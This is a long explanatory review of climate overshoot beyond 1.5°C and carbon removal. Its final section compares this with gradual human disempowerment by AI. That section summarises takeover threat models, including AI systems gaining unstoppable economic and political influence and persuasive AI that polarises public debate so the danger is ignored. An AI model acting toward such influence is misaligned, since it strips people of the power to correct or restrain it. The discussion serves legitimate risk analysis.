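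The method of cooling also affects what is restored. Some researchers have proposed reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to lower the peak of an overshoot. At the first international conference on overshoot, in 2025, Yi-Ling Hwong of the research institute IIASA presented simulations of a world returned to 1.5°C this way. According to Carbon Brief, rainfall recovered in some northern regions but many southern regions dried out, and some tropical regions had more extreme night-time heat than in a 2°C world without the intervention. Schleussner and colleagues add that people might have to continue both the reflection and carbon removal for centuries.

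### Sea level, frozen ground and glaciers

The clearest lasting effect in the 2024 study is on sea level, which would rise by about 80 cm by 2300 even without an overshoot. Each century above 1.5°C adds about 40 cm, and at the high end of the range the total could be about three times the central estimate. UNEP's path with 70 years above the limit would therefore add nearly 30 cm.

The study also estimated how much carbon dioxide and methane would escape from thawing permafrost and warming northern peat. Each century of overshoot adds 0.02°C to global temperature in 2300, or 0.04°C at the high end. The central estimate equals the warming from about one year of current carbon dioxide emissions, so this feedback alone would do little to prevent a return to 1.5°C. Abrupt releases from fires, dying forests or collapsing peat could add more, and the researchers warn that climate models may not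 capture them.

These are rough rules. The simulated paths behind them all cool at a similar rate after net zero, so Schleussner and colleagues caution that the relation could differ for more extreme or milder overshoots. Other simulations support the direction of the result. In both of Smith and colleagues' models, the ocean kept expanding as it warmed and kept losing oxygen until 2300, whatever happened at the surface. *Persistent High-Latitude Ocean Warming and Global Sea Level Rise Following Temporary Overshoots*, which describes GFDL-ESM2M runs to 2500, also reports lasting effects on the ocean.

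Glaciers also respond slowly. In *Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5 °C*, Schuster, Maussion and colleagues (2025) simulated a peak of 3°C and then a return to 1.5°C. By 2500, the world's glaciers had lost 11% more mass than if warming had stopped at 1.5°C. In a news article, the Natural History Museum in London attributes the 11% to overshooting 1.5°C, but the figure applies to a peak far above UNEP's best case. The museum also reports that large polar glaciers would still be melting in 2500.

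Schuster and colleagues also found that regrowing glaciers can cause a water shortage downstream. While a glacier shrinks, its meltwater adds to the river below. When it grows again, it stores snow, and the river can carry less water than it would below a glacier of constant size. They call this "trough water". In half of the river basins they studied, glaciers supplied less water for decades to centuries after the peak than they did without an overshoot.

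### Why risk can stay high after a hazard has fallen

None of these simulations show whether people would be as safe as before. To assess that, Reisinger and colleagues use a framework with four parts. The first is the hazard, meaning the heatwave, drought or flood itself, and it is the only part that cooling affects directly. The second is exposure, meaning the people, property and ecosystems in the hazard's way, and the third is vulnerability, or how badly they would suffer. The fourth is the response to climate change, which can itself cause harm.

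Reisinger and colleagues illustrate the framework with four thought experiments, which are not projections. Each compares a world that has returned to 1.5°C with one that never exceeded it.

| Example | Hazard after the return | Other changes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malnutrition and rural poverty from drought | Mostly back down | People are poorer and less healthy | Higher |
| Coastal erosion and flooding | Still growing | More exposure and vulnerability | Higher |
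| Disturbed ecosystems | Back down | Carbon removal takes up land | Higher |
| Deaths in heatwaves | Back down | People have adapted well | Lower |

In the drought example, a run of failed harvests leaves families poorer and some children stunted. When the rains improve, the next drought may be no worse than one before the overshoot, but it hits people who are less able to cope. In *Climate u-turn?*, Reisinger told Climate Foresight that vulnerability would probably remain much higher after temperatures returned, partly because institutions would have eroded.

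The effort to return to 1.5°C could itself damage ecosystems. Planting trees or energy crops on a very large scale to remove carbon dioxide would take land from habitats that the heat had already weakened. Some of this risk is avoidable, because other ways of lowering temperature need less land.

Only the heatwave example ends with a lower risk than in a world that never passed 1.5°C. It assumes that the hot decades prompt governments to improve buildings and public health, and that these improvements remain when the heat eases. The example shows that adaptation can outweigh a temporary rise in the hazard, but it is a poor reason to prefer an overshoot, because governments could make the same improvements without one and avoid the deaths from the extra heat.

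Early estimates suggest that the lasting losses would be large. At the 2025 conference, Samuel Lüthi of the University of Bern presented projections based on deaths in 850 places worldwide. A path that exceeded 1.5°C by 0.1°C to 0.3°C and returned by 2100 led to 15% more heat-related deaths this century than one that stayed within 0.1°C of the limit. Lüthi also found that ten years at 1.6°C did about as much harm as five years at 1.7°C. Both amount to one degree-year above the limit, so the size and length of an overshoot are roughly interchangeable for heat deaths, as they are on a smooth damage curve.

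Marta Mastropietro of Politecnico di Milano studied the human development index, which combines health, education and living standards. In her preliminary results, societies recovered less than half of the damage even on the most optimistic overshoot path. Her calculation did not include sea-level rise.

### Why adaptation plans cannot wait for the decline

Schleussner and colleagues advise against building a sea wall or a hospital for 1.5°C in the hope of tolerating a few bad decades. They find that even if a hazard reverses almost completely, a plan would have to look at least 50 years ahead for its expected decline to affect a decision made now. The European Union's adaptation strategy covers three decades, and many national plans cover no more.

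Economic appraisal shortens the horizon further, because planners usually discount future benefits. At the study's three example discount rates, a €100 benefit in 50 years is worth the following amounts today.

| Yearly discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | €50 |
| 4.3% | €12 |
| 7% | €3 |

At the higher rates, planners would prepare for peak warming even if they were certain that temperature would later fall, and they cannot be certain. If a town built for 1.5°C and warming stayed permanently at 1.8°C, its defences would be too weak for as long as they stood. Building for the peak might waste some money if temperature fell, but it would protect people either way.

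Sea level is the main exception. It depends on how far and how fast temperature falls over centuries, so the prospect of a return matters when a city decides whether to defend a coastline permanently or retreat from it. Reisinger and colleagues also warn that if wealthy governments believe cooling will solve the problem, they may see less need to pay for adaptation in poorer countries, where people would suffer most during the overshoot.

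### What reverses and what does not

Taken together, the simulations and Reisinger and colleagues' review suggest the following order.

| After a return to 1.5°C | Examples | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses | Average and extreme heat in many land regions | Close behind global temperature |
| Reverses late | Arctic sea ice | Years to decades |
| Reverses late | Atlantic circulation in some models, some ecosystems | Decades to centuries |
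| Keeps worsening, but more slowly | Sea level, deep-ocean warming, loss of land ice | Centuries to millennia |
| Never reverses | Deaths, extinct species, lost cultural sites | Permanent |

Some outcomes could belong in more than one row. An ecosystem may recover late or settle into a different state, depending on which species it has lost. A child who grows up during the hottest decades may suffer lifelong effects of malnutrition, even though the drought that caused it belongs in the first row. A coastal town submerged by rising seas is lost to everyone now living, even if the water recedes after thousands of years.

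*Approaching 1.5°C from above*, a commentary on UNEP's report by the New Zealand group Lawyers for Climate Action, describes overshoot as "not a point of no return". That is a reasonable description of global temperature, but overshoot would still bring many smaller irreversible losses, such as the extinction of a species. The longer it lasts, the more of these losses people and ecosystems will suffer.

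### Returning or settling at the peak

Returning to 1.5°C, rather than staying at the peak temperature, would reduce future harm. Lenton and colleagues estimate that cooling from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would spare about 400 million people from living in unprecedented heat. In the 2024 study, a slow temperature decline after the peak led to 40 cm less sea-level rise by 2300 than holding temperature constant, and perhaps 1.5 metres less at the high end of the range. The decline also lowers the long-run risk of tipping.

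The case for settling at the peak is that cooling would take money and land that people could use for food, nature and adaptation. Ruben Prütz of the Potsdam Institute told the 2025 conference that land-based removal could in some cases harm biodiversity more than the warming itself. Cooling also has little political support. Oliver Geden, who also worked on Reisinger and colleagues' review, said at the conference that returning to 1.5°C is "not a political project yet". Few countries have promised to remove more than they emit, and Geden suspected that rich countries feared demands to remove even more.

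Reisinger and colleagues do not take a side, because researchers have not measured how much lower the risks would be after a return, or who would bear the burden of cooling. Economists have often studied instead whether to avoid overshoot in the first place. Dodds and colleagues found that overshooting 1.5°C would cost the world more than staying below it, unless they assumed very low damage, no benefit from cleaner air and a high discount rate. That was a good argument for cutting emissions earlier, but it does not show whether a world already at 1.8°C should pay to cool back down.

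A middle course is to balance emissions and removals of all greenhouse gases, as governments aim to do under the Paris Agreement. This goes further than net-zero carbon dioxide, because farming will probably continue to emit some methane, which governments would have to offset by removing carbon dioxide. Steady methane emissions add little new warming, while the removals keep reducing the total of carbon dioxide, so temperatures gradually fall. Schleussner and colleagues estimate this cooling at 0.03°C to 0.04°C per decade. At that rate, a return from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would take 75 to 100 years.

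Schleussner and colleagues favour a low peak and a gradual decline with no fixed end point. They distinguish this from a deliberate overshoot, in which governments accept a higher peak because they trust they can bring temperature back down to the target and hold it there. Their approach suits the evidence better, because it relies less on promises about a distant date and most of the permanent losses depend on what happens around the peak. But, like the increment view, it gives voters no standard for judging a government.

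Governments could postpone the choice until they approach net zero, an option that Reisinger and colleagues also describe. By then they would know more about the peak temperature and the cost of removal. They would have to start building removal capacity sooner, because in the less favorable of the 2,237 runs they would need up to 200 billion tonnes of net removal just to stop further warming.

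## Carbon removal: how much a return needs and how much exists

Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air through human activity and storing it durably. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field published in June, excludes capturing carbon dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust, which prevents an emission but removes nothing from the air. It also excludes turning carbon dioxide from the air into jet fuel, because the gas escapes again when the fuel burns.

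Scientists and governments disagree about how long removed carbon has to stay stored. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels warms the planet for millennia, so some scientists want any removal that offsets it to store carbon for at least 1,000 years. Edwards and colleagues accept storage that lasts for decades, and over half of the 27 standards they cite require only 10 to 50 years. This matters for a return to 1.5°C because carbon that escapes after 50 years will warm the planet again.

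### Five methods and how they fail

Planting trees is by far the most common method of carbon removal. Trees take in carbon dioxide as they grow and hold the carbon in wood and soil for decades to centuries. Fire, drought, disease and felling can release it. A mature forest absorbs much less than a young one, so each planted area can store only a limited amount.

Bioenergy with carbon capture involves burning or fermenting plants for energy, capturing the resulting carbon dioxide and injecting it deep underground. Good sites can hold it for more than ten thousand years. Leaks are unlikely, but operators have to watch for them, and a plant in Illinois stopped injecting for most of a year from October 2024 after fluid moved in its storage reservoir. Emissions from growing and processing the plants are the larger problem. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) cites an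 analysis of a bioethanol plant that included farming, land clearance and production. The analysis found 1.68 tonnes of emissions for every tonne captured.

Direct air capture uses chemicals that bind carbon dioxide from the air and then release it in concentrated form, usually for storage underground. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of the air, so the process takes a lot of energy. Capture plants have performed below their design capacity. Orca, an early plant in Iceland, captured much less in 2023 than planned. Direct air capture worldwide removed only about 1,500 tonnes in 2025.

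People make biochar, a form of charcoal, by heating plant material with little oxygen, and they usually mix it into soil. It decays much more slowly than the plants would have, though warmer soil speeds up the decay. Biochar accounts for nearly three quarters of removal by the newer methods, although two thirds of the biochar came from wood, and the trees had taken most of that carbon from the air in earlier years.

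Enhanced weathering speeds up a natural reaction between rock and carbon dioxide. Farmers spread crushed rock such as basalt on fields, where it reacts with carbon dioxide dissolved in water, and rivers carry the carbon to the ocean in a stable form. The reaction takes months to centuries, and some of the carbon escapes before it reaches the ocean. Companies spread nearly 100,000 tonnes of basalt in India and Brazil in 2024 and 2025, but Smith and colleagues could confirm only 3,800 tonnes of removal worldwide in 2025.

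*Costs and potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of what each method costs and how much it could remove. The cautious estimates below allow for limits such as food production and energy supply. The last column shows how much removal modellers include in scenarios with the fastest feasible emission cuts. Amounts are in billions of tonnes a year.

| Method | Cost per tonne | Cautious estimate of potential | Removal in scenarios, 2050 |
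|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | $5–53 | Up to 2.2 more than today | 3.3–8.4 |
| Bioenergy with capture | $15–400 | 0.1–0.9 from energy crops | 0.7–4.2 |
| Direct air capture | $400–2,500 | 0.5–5 | Under 0.1 to 1.8 |
| Biochar | $70–360 | Up to 2.7 | Under 0.1 to 1.1 |
| Enhanced weathering | $50 to over $300 | Up to 0.7 | Under 0.1 to 1.5 |

### The sum for a return from 1.8°C

Returning from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would take 660 billion tonnes of net removal, or 16.5 billion tonnes a year for 40 years. The total is between 480 and 1,110 billion tonnes across the likely range of the climate's response. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) gives about 1.7°C as the lowest peak in the updated scenarios, and returning to 1.5°C from there would take 440 billion tonnes.

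Gross removal would have to be higher, because some emissions would continue. Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios*, asked eight modelling teams how quickly the world could cut emissions if every country took part. In the median result, the world reached net zero around 2050 while still emitting about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and removing the same amount. If those emissions continued during the return, gross removal would have to be about 27 billion tonnes a year, roughly 12 times the current amount.

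With today's forests included, the upper ends of the cautious estimates in the table add up to less than 14 billion tonnes a year. This total is too high because bioenergy and biochar compete for the same plants. Other methods could add to it, including storing more carbon in farm soils and adding alkaline minerals to the sea. Direct air capture has no firm physical limit, but Fuss and colleagues report that using it to remove one billion tonnes a year could raise world energy demand by 5% to 6%. At that rate, removing 16.5 billion tonnes a year would take energy equal to more than 80% of current world use. A return within 40 years therefore seems infeasible if it depends on removal alone.

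None of the modelling teams produced such a path. In their median results, gross removal reaches 15.3 billion tonnes a year in 2100, but most of it offsets continuing emissions, leaving net removal of about 5.6 billion tonnes. Even if net removal ran at that rate from 2050 to 2100, it would total 280 billion tonnes and cool the planet by about 0.13°C. Yet temperature in these scenarios falls by 0.24°C to 0.37°C from its peak.

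Much of the cooling must have another cause, and Gidden and colleagues point to further cuts in methane. Because methane is short-lived, cutting it lowers temperature and could reduce the 660 billion tonnes considerably. But the cooling tails off once methane emissions stop falling, and a world that had already cut them to limit peak warming to 1.8°C would have less methane left to cut.

### Why today's removal does not count towards the total

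People now remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and forests account for nearly all of it. At that rate, removing 660 billion tonnes would take 300 years, even if all emissions stopped tomorrow.

None of the present removal counts towards the 660 billion tonnes, because the emissions figures already account for it. People emit about 44 billion tonnes a year, and removal reduces this to the net 42 billion that drives warming. Even with this removal, the planet is warming at 0.27°C a decade. Removal would have to continue, and grow by many billions of tonnes, before net emissions fell below zero and temperature began to drop.

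Maintaining this removal will take effort because today's young forests will absorb less as they mature. Smith and colleagues put the amount at 1.8 to 2.6 billion tonnes, but think the true figure is probably lower than their estimate because the models behind it leave out fires and droughts. Some of the removal comes from trees growing back on abandoned farmland, which may not have been intended as climate policy.

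Government accounts can make carbon removal look larger than it is. Extra carbon dioxide in the air makes plants grow faster and absorb more carbon, and many governments include this natural uptake when they report on their forests. Under their rules, the world would appear to reach net zero about five years before it actually did. Gidden and colleagues warn that if every country met its targets on this basis, the world would still miss its temperature goal.

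### How fast the newer methods are growing

Methods other than forestry and soil management removed about 2 million tonnes in 2025. Edwards and colleagues put the growth of these methods at 40% a year, while Smith and colleagues give 36% for 2020 to 2025. If growth continued at 40% until 2050, these methods would remove about 9 billion tonnes a year, compared with about 4.5 billion at 36%. Because a small difference in the growth rate halves the result, neither projection is a reliable forecast.

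If removal by the newer methods grows by 40% a year, it will reach 11 million tonnes in 2030, compared with 70 million in the scenarios with the fastest emission cuts. To reach 70 million, removal would have to double every year. Plants operating or under construction would bring capacity to 8.4 million tonnes by 2030. In recent years, companies have achieved only about a fifth of the increases they projected.

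An earlier edition of the survey, which relied on company announcements, projected more than 11 million tonnes for 2025. A major reason for the shortfall was the delay of one project to capture carbon dioxide from 30 bioethanol plants in the American Midwest. Its developers put their pipeline on hold until 2028 because of local opposition.

Government pledges are also too low. Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *The CDR gap*, estimate that national plans total 3.6 billion tonnes of removal a year in 2050, compared with 8.8 billion in the scenarios with the fastest emissions cuts. The shortfall of 5.2 billion tonnes includes about 0.7 billion from the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Closing the shortfall would bring the world to about net zero but would not cool the planet, because removal in 2050 would mostly offset that year's emissions.

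Lamb and colleagues regard 5.2 billion tonnes as a minimum, because gross emissions in the scenarios fall by 38% between 2025 and 2035, far faster than governments plan. If governments delayed these cuts by ten years, peak warming would be about 0.15°C higher. Total removal this century would rise from 841 to 1,005 billion tonnes, and the world would spend 68 years above 1.5°C instead of 55.

It is hard to tell how much carbon removal governments have pledged, because most do not separate it from emission cuts. Indonesia's latest climate plan puts its net land emissions in 2019 at 221 million tonnes, while a report it had filed less than a year earlier put them at 819 million. Any estimate of how much removal Indonesia has promised depends on which figure is used.

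### Limits on land and underground storage

Estimates of technically possible removal can far exceed what people would accept. In *Sustainability limits needed for CO₂ removal* (2024), Alexandra Deprez and colleagues calculated that removal at the IPCC's upper estimates for forests and bioenergy could take up to 29 million square kilometres of land, about three times the area of the United States, and could push more than 300 million people into food insecurity. They wanted the IPCC to assess how much removal is sustainable as well as how much is possible. Fuss and colleagues now report sustainability limits for several methods, and some scenarios exceed them.

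The scenarios also store a great deal of carbon in forests and soils, where it could escape. In Lamb and colleagues' figures for the fastest cuts, forests and soils remove 405 billion tonnes this century. If fire and drought released a tenth of that, the planet would warm by about 0.02°C, as much as it does from a year of current emissions. The loss is small compared with the whole return, but people would have to offset it with more removal, in a climate where forests burn more easily.

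Underground storage is safer but also finite. Fuss and colleagues put the theoretical capacity at 10,000 billion tonnes or more, of which perhaps 1,000 billion is usable in practice. In *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage* (2025), Matthew Gidden and colleagues excluded sites with risks such as earthquakes or leaks near towns and estimated that about 1,460 billion tonnes remained. Using all of it for net removal could lower global temperature by about 0.7°C.

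A return from 1.8°C to 1.5°C that relied entirely on underground storage would use nearly half of that space. Power stations and cement works that capture their own emissions would need some of the rest. There is enough space for a single return of 0.3°C, but future generations could not reuse the space it filled for their own overshoot, which limits how many times people can cool the planet.

### Costs and buyers in 2026

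Costs vary too widely for an average to be very useful. *Comparative Carbon Removal*, a study of four newer methods in the United States, found costs between $29 and $1,076 a tonne after counting tax subsidies and income from by-products. Direct air capture might fall to between $100 and $600 a tonne if companies built enough of it to capture billions of tonnes. Bioenergy could become more expensive as it expands, because demand would push up the price of plant material.

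At an optimistic $100 a tonne, removing 660 billion tonnes would cost $66 trillion, or $1.65 trillion a year for 40 years. That is 1.65% of annual output in a $100 trillion world economy, not counting the cost of offsetting continuing emissions.

On the damage curve based on DICE, cooling from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would save about 0.34% of output a year, or $340 billion. If the economy stayed the same size, the cooling would take more than 190 years to pay for itself. If damages were six times as large, as Bilal and Känzig estimate, it would take a little over 30 years. Whether returning to 1.5°C is a good investment therefore depends heavily on how large the damages are, which is disputed. Economic growth would shorten both periods, and the calculation leaves out much that people would pay to protect.

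Removal also has few buyers. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide benefits the whole world, but often the only thing the remover can sell is a certificate. Companies buy these certificates voluntarily. Johnstone, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary demand for CDR*, found that Microsoft bought more than 80% of the certificates from newer removal methods in 2024 and 2025. Buyers signed contracts for 30.2 million tonnes in 2025, nearly four times as much as the year before, but suppliers received certificates for only 1.2 million tonnes of completed removal.

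In April, Carbon Pulse's *Microsoft's 'pause' in CDR buying is a stark wake-up call* (2026) described a reported halt in Microsoft's purchases. Edwards and colleagues more cautiously describe changes in the pace of its buying, but they too see dependence on one customer as a weakness. Price is another obstacle. In a June survey by the market tracker CDR.fyi (2026), buyers and suppliers still disagreed about the price of removal, and respondents expected a gap of roughly $48 a tonne even in 2030.

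Governments could create demand by making polluters buy removal, but few have begun. According to Carbon Brief's *The current state of ‘carbon dioxide removal’ around the world* (2026), only the European Union has a legally binding target for an amount of removal. It requires land to provide 310 million tonnes of net removal a year by 2030. Among the G20 countries, only Britain and Australia have specific goals for expanding the newer methods.

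### How removal entered climate models

Researchers first proposed large-scale removal as a precaution. In 2001 Michael Obersteiner and colleagues suggested in *Science* that bioenergy with carbon capture could be a safeguard if climate change turned out worse than expected. Economic modellers soon found that it also made low temperature targets cheaper to reach. When a model minimizes the cost of reaching a given temperature in 2100, its pathways can include higher emissions now and removal of the carbon dioxide later.

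Delay looks cheap partly because modellers discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne for $300 in 50 years' time costs about $26 in today's terms. The model therefore uses it in place of an emission cut that costs $50 today. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues found in 2019 that lowering the rate from 5% to 2% reduced net-negative emissions this century by about 300 billion tonnes. The amount of removal in a scenario thus depends on both technology and a judgement about how much to value the future.

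By the IPCC's 2014 report, large-scale carbon removal had become normal in scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C. Sabine Fuss and colleagues counted 116 such scenarios in the report, and 101 of them had net-negative emissions later in the century. Bioenergy with carbon capture then hardly existed outside a few trial projects.

### Does the promise of removal delay emission cuts?

Kevin Anderson, a climate scientist at the University of Manchester, and Glen Peters of CICERO criticized this reliance in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), calling it "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If governments emit more now because they expect removal later, and the removal fails, they cannot go back and make the cuts they skipped. Poor people who emitted little will suffer most. Anderson and Peters accepted research into removal, but wanted governments to plan their emission cuts as if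 it would not work at scale.

Klaus Lackner and colleagues replied in *Science* that this would push aside an option the world might badly need. In 2018, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues modelled how far other changes could replace carbon removal, such as eating less meat, using energy more efficiently and switching to renewable electricity faster. These changes greatly reduced the need for bioenergy with carbon capture, but nearly every case still included some carbon removal.

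Both sides have a stronger case now than they had then. Warming is about to pass 1.5°C, and nobody has found a way back without removal. But emissions have kept rising, while removal by the newer methods has reached only 2 million tonnes a year, which is the failure Anderson and Peters feared. This doesn't prove that the promise of removal delayed emissions cuts, since governments had plenty of other reasons to put them off.

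There is little direct evidence on whether the prospect of carbon removal weakens support for cutting emissions. In a 2017 experiment by Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, Americans who read about carbon removal saw climate change as less of a threat, which slightly lowered their support for cutting emissions. Christine Merk and colleagues found no such effect among Germans told about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, who bought at least as many carbon offsets as people who had not heard of the idea. Neither experiment is strong evidence of how finance ministries or oil companies would respond, because they have far more to gain from delay than survey respondents do.

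Under a single net target, a government can replace an emission cut this decade with a promise of removal in the 2040s. A practical remedy, proposed by Duncan McLaren and colleagues in 2019, is to set separate targets for cuts and removal, so that a failure to deliver removal would not excuse a failure to cut emissions. The European Union has partly done this by limiting how much removal can count towards its 2030 climate target. The reserve of removal capacity that Schleussner and colleagues want would need similar protection. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Safe scale-up of CO₂ removal is needed to tackle hard-to-abate emissions* also supports a reserve, but warns that sustainability constrains how far removal can grow.

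### Who would pay for net-negative emissions

Until a country reaches net zero, its government can make polluters pay for removal. Suppose it charges €100 for each tonne emitted and pays €100 for each tonne removed. If the country emits 30 million tonnes a year and removes 30 million, the income covers the cost. Once it cuts emissions to 20 million tonnes and removes 40 million, the government collects €2 billion and pays out €4 billion. Taxpayers have to cover the difference every year for as long as the cooling continues, and most of the benefit goes to people in other countries.

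In their SWP briefing, Oliver Geden and Andy Reisinger expect this to turn carbon pricing from a source of income into a heavy financial burden. They have seen no convincing explanation of how a country would gain economically by going first. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory game, groups bought enough of the chips that stood for carbon removal only when they knew almost exactly where catastrophe began. A return from 1.8°C to 1.5°C has no such point.

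Under the UN climate treaty, richer countries are supposed to take the lead, so Geden and Reisinger conclude that these countries would have to adopt national net-negative targets, which commit them to removing more greenhouse gas than they emit. Geden and Reisinger recommend a target for 2060 for the European Union. Denmark is the only member state with a net-negative target so far, and aims to cut emissions by 110% by 2050. Poorer members might demand that Denmark, France and Germany go far below zero and let them follow later. Power stations could also go below zero early, while farms would probably continue to emit.

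The same dispute would arise between countries on a larger scale. Geden and Reisinger think China, India and Saudi Arabia prefer to focus on staying well below 2°C, which would not require a return to 1.5°C. If only a few rich countries reached net-negative emissions, the rest of the world's emissions could cancel out their removal. The countries that pay first would therefore want some assurance that others will at least reach net zero.

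### Solar geoengineering as a stopgap

Because removal would take so long, some researchers have proposed using solar geoengineering to hold temperature down in the meantime. In the most studied version, aircraft would release fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight into space. This could cool the planet within a year or two, and people could phase it out as removal lowered carbon dioxide levels. It would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and in simulations it did not restore every region's rainfall. The particles also fall out of the air within a couple of years, so if a war or political dispute stopped the flights, most of the warming they had offset would return within a decade or two. In 2023, the Climate Overshoot Commission recommended more research and a moratorium on deployment. The proposal makes most sense if people can count on removal to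 end the need for it. At the 5.6 billion tonnes of net removal a year that the fastest scenarios reach in 2100, removing 660 billion tonnes would take nearly 120 years, and successive governments would have to keep the flights going or find another way to cool the planet.

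## Gradual disempowerment and the meaning of a danger line once crossed

How hard it would be for people to regain influence over their economy and government depends on how they lose it. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, companies, governments and individuals hand work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply than people. People lose influence as a side effect, without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning a takeover.

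### Work, culture and government

The scenario starts with paid work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and most consumers earn what they spend by working. Companies therefore have to make things people want. They also have to hire people, who can strike or refuse the job. If AI does the work, workers lose their wages, and people have less influence over companies both as customers and as workers.

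Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect companies to replace people with AI even if their managers have doubts. A firm that keeps a person in charge of every decision may react too slowly to compete. Training a person takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social insurance for human workers, and these rules have few equivalents for AI. And if students and companies expect a job to disappear, they invest less in training for it, which makes automating it more attractive.

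Rising wages could be falsely reassuring. In a simple model based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. A government that tracked only wages would see improvement until shortly before they collapsed.

In culture, people have been protected so far because ideas and customs could spread only through them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can already write, recommend and respond to cultural works, so a harmful idea might one day spread without many human followers. AI companions and tutors are also more patient than most people can be, which gives users a good reason to prefer them.

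Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to an oil state, whose rulers depend less on citizens' taxes and so have less reason to listen to them. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order, and a government with automated forces would no longer have to worry about such refusals. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the ministers and carried out the policies.

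### How one loss leads to another

Voters can use the state to restrain companies, but companies can also influence voters and the state, so these parts of society may not correct each other. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to do the same.

A remedy can also preserve some of people's economic influence while reducing their political influence. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people have money to spend, but they depend on the state and the state no longer depends on their taxes.

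A small calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Let each point of economic influence that people lose cost them *a* points of political influence, and let each point of political influence they lose cost them *b* points of economic influence. An initial economic loss of one point then grows to

total economic loss = 1 ÷ (1 − ab)

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4, the total loss is 1.25 points; if both are 0.9, it is more than 5 points. Once *ab* reaches 1, the loss keeps growing until there is little left to lose, which would be a true tipping point. But *a* could be negative, because people who lose their jobs may vote for tighter control of AI. If *a* is −0.5 and *b* is still 0.4, the initial loss shrinks to 0.83 points. Nobody has measured either number, and much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about their size and sign.

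Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to reinforce each other and become impossible to reverse in practice, because people would be losing the means by which societies correct their mistakes. They think people can still intervene today. Their case for irreversibility rests on an argument about incentives. They don't claim to know how much influence people could lose before the loss became irreversible, and they list the location of any thresholds or tipping points as an open research question.

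### Four ways to place the line

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI system with one that builds up from many smaller harms. In the second kind, disruptions such as mass surveillance, false information and job losses gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids.

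Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to greenhouse gases because each contribution looks minor but the total is dangerous. The comparison helps explain why nobody feels responsible, but it is a weaker guide to where the danger lies. A tonne of carbon dioxide adds a known amount of warming wherever people emit it, whereas a fake video or a lost job has no fixed effect on a society's fragility. Kasirzadeh leaves setting a critical threshold to other work. She allows for partial recoveries, so one bad year in her scenario does not settle the outcome.

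In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo focuses on a different marker, the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to make much difference. That day could come years before AI controls anything important. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems are spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition makes it impossible to slow their development or keep them out of powerful positions. In another, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the danger seriously.

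*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the strictest definition. Under it, permanent disempowerment requires both that people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and that no realistic means of restoring it remains. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. People keep meaningful influence in this sense if they can shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates, even if they do not supervise every action.

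These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same country, such as one where most people still have jobs and every adult can vote, but AI companies finance all the main parties and no law to restrain those companies can pass. Kokotajlo could say that this country has passed the point of no return. Sienicki and Sienicki would say that its people are not yet disempowered, because they still have some influence, although they may be certain to lose it. Kasirzadeh would ask how well the country could withstand a shock. Kulveit and colleagues would probably say it is well on the way to disempowerment, but they give no figure for how far along it is.

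The gap between Kokotajlo's definition and the one in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* resembles the delay between emissions and melting ice. People can commit themselves to a loss long before it happens. A danger line based on how much influence people have today could therefore reveal the loss only after it was too late to prevent it.

### What a danger line can do after people cross it

An agreed danger line would still apply after it was crossed, as 1.5°C does, because it depends on a decision about what is acceptable. If a hypothetical rule said that workers' share of national output must not fall below 40%, and the share fell to 34%, people could still say that it was six points too low, count the years it stayed below the line and demand a date for its return. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal by Stix and colleagues to judge any loss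 of control by its severity and persistence, which correspond to the magnitude and duration of a temperature overshoot.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. On their account, people can lose control by giving up when their first goal fails, because control includes the ability to choose a new one. This is a good argument against abandoning a danger line as soon as it is crossed. People who concluded at 39% that the matter was over would give up some of the influence the line was meant to protect.

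The labour-share rule would be easier to cheat than a temperature limit, though. A government could keep the share above 40% by paying millions of people to do work that nobody needed. In the scenario of gradual disempowerment, people have influence because they are needed, and pay is only a sign that they are. Those workers would have little leverage, because a strike would harm no one.

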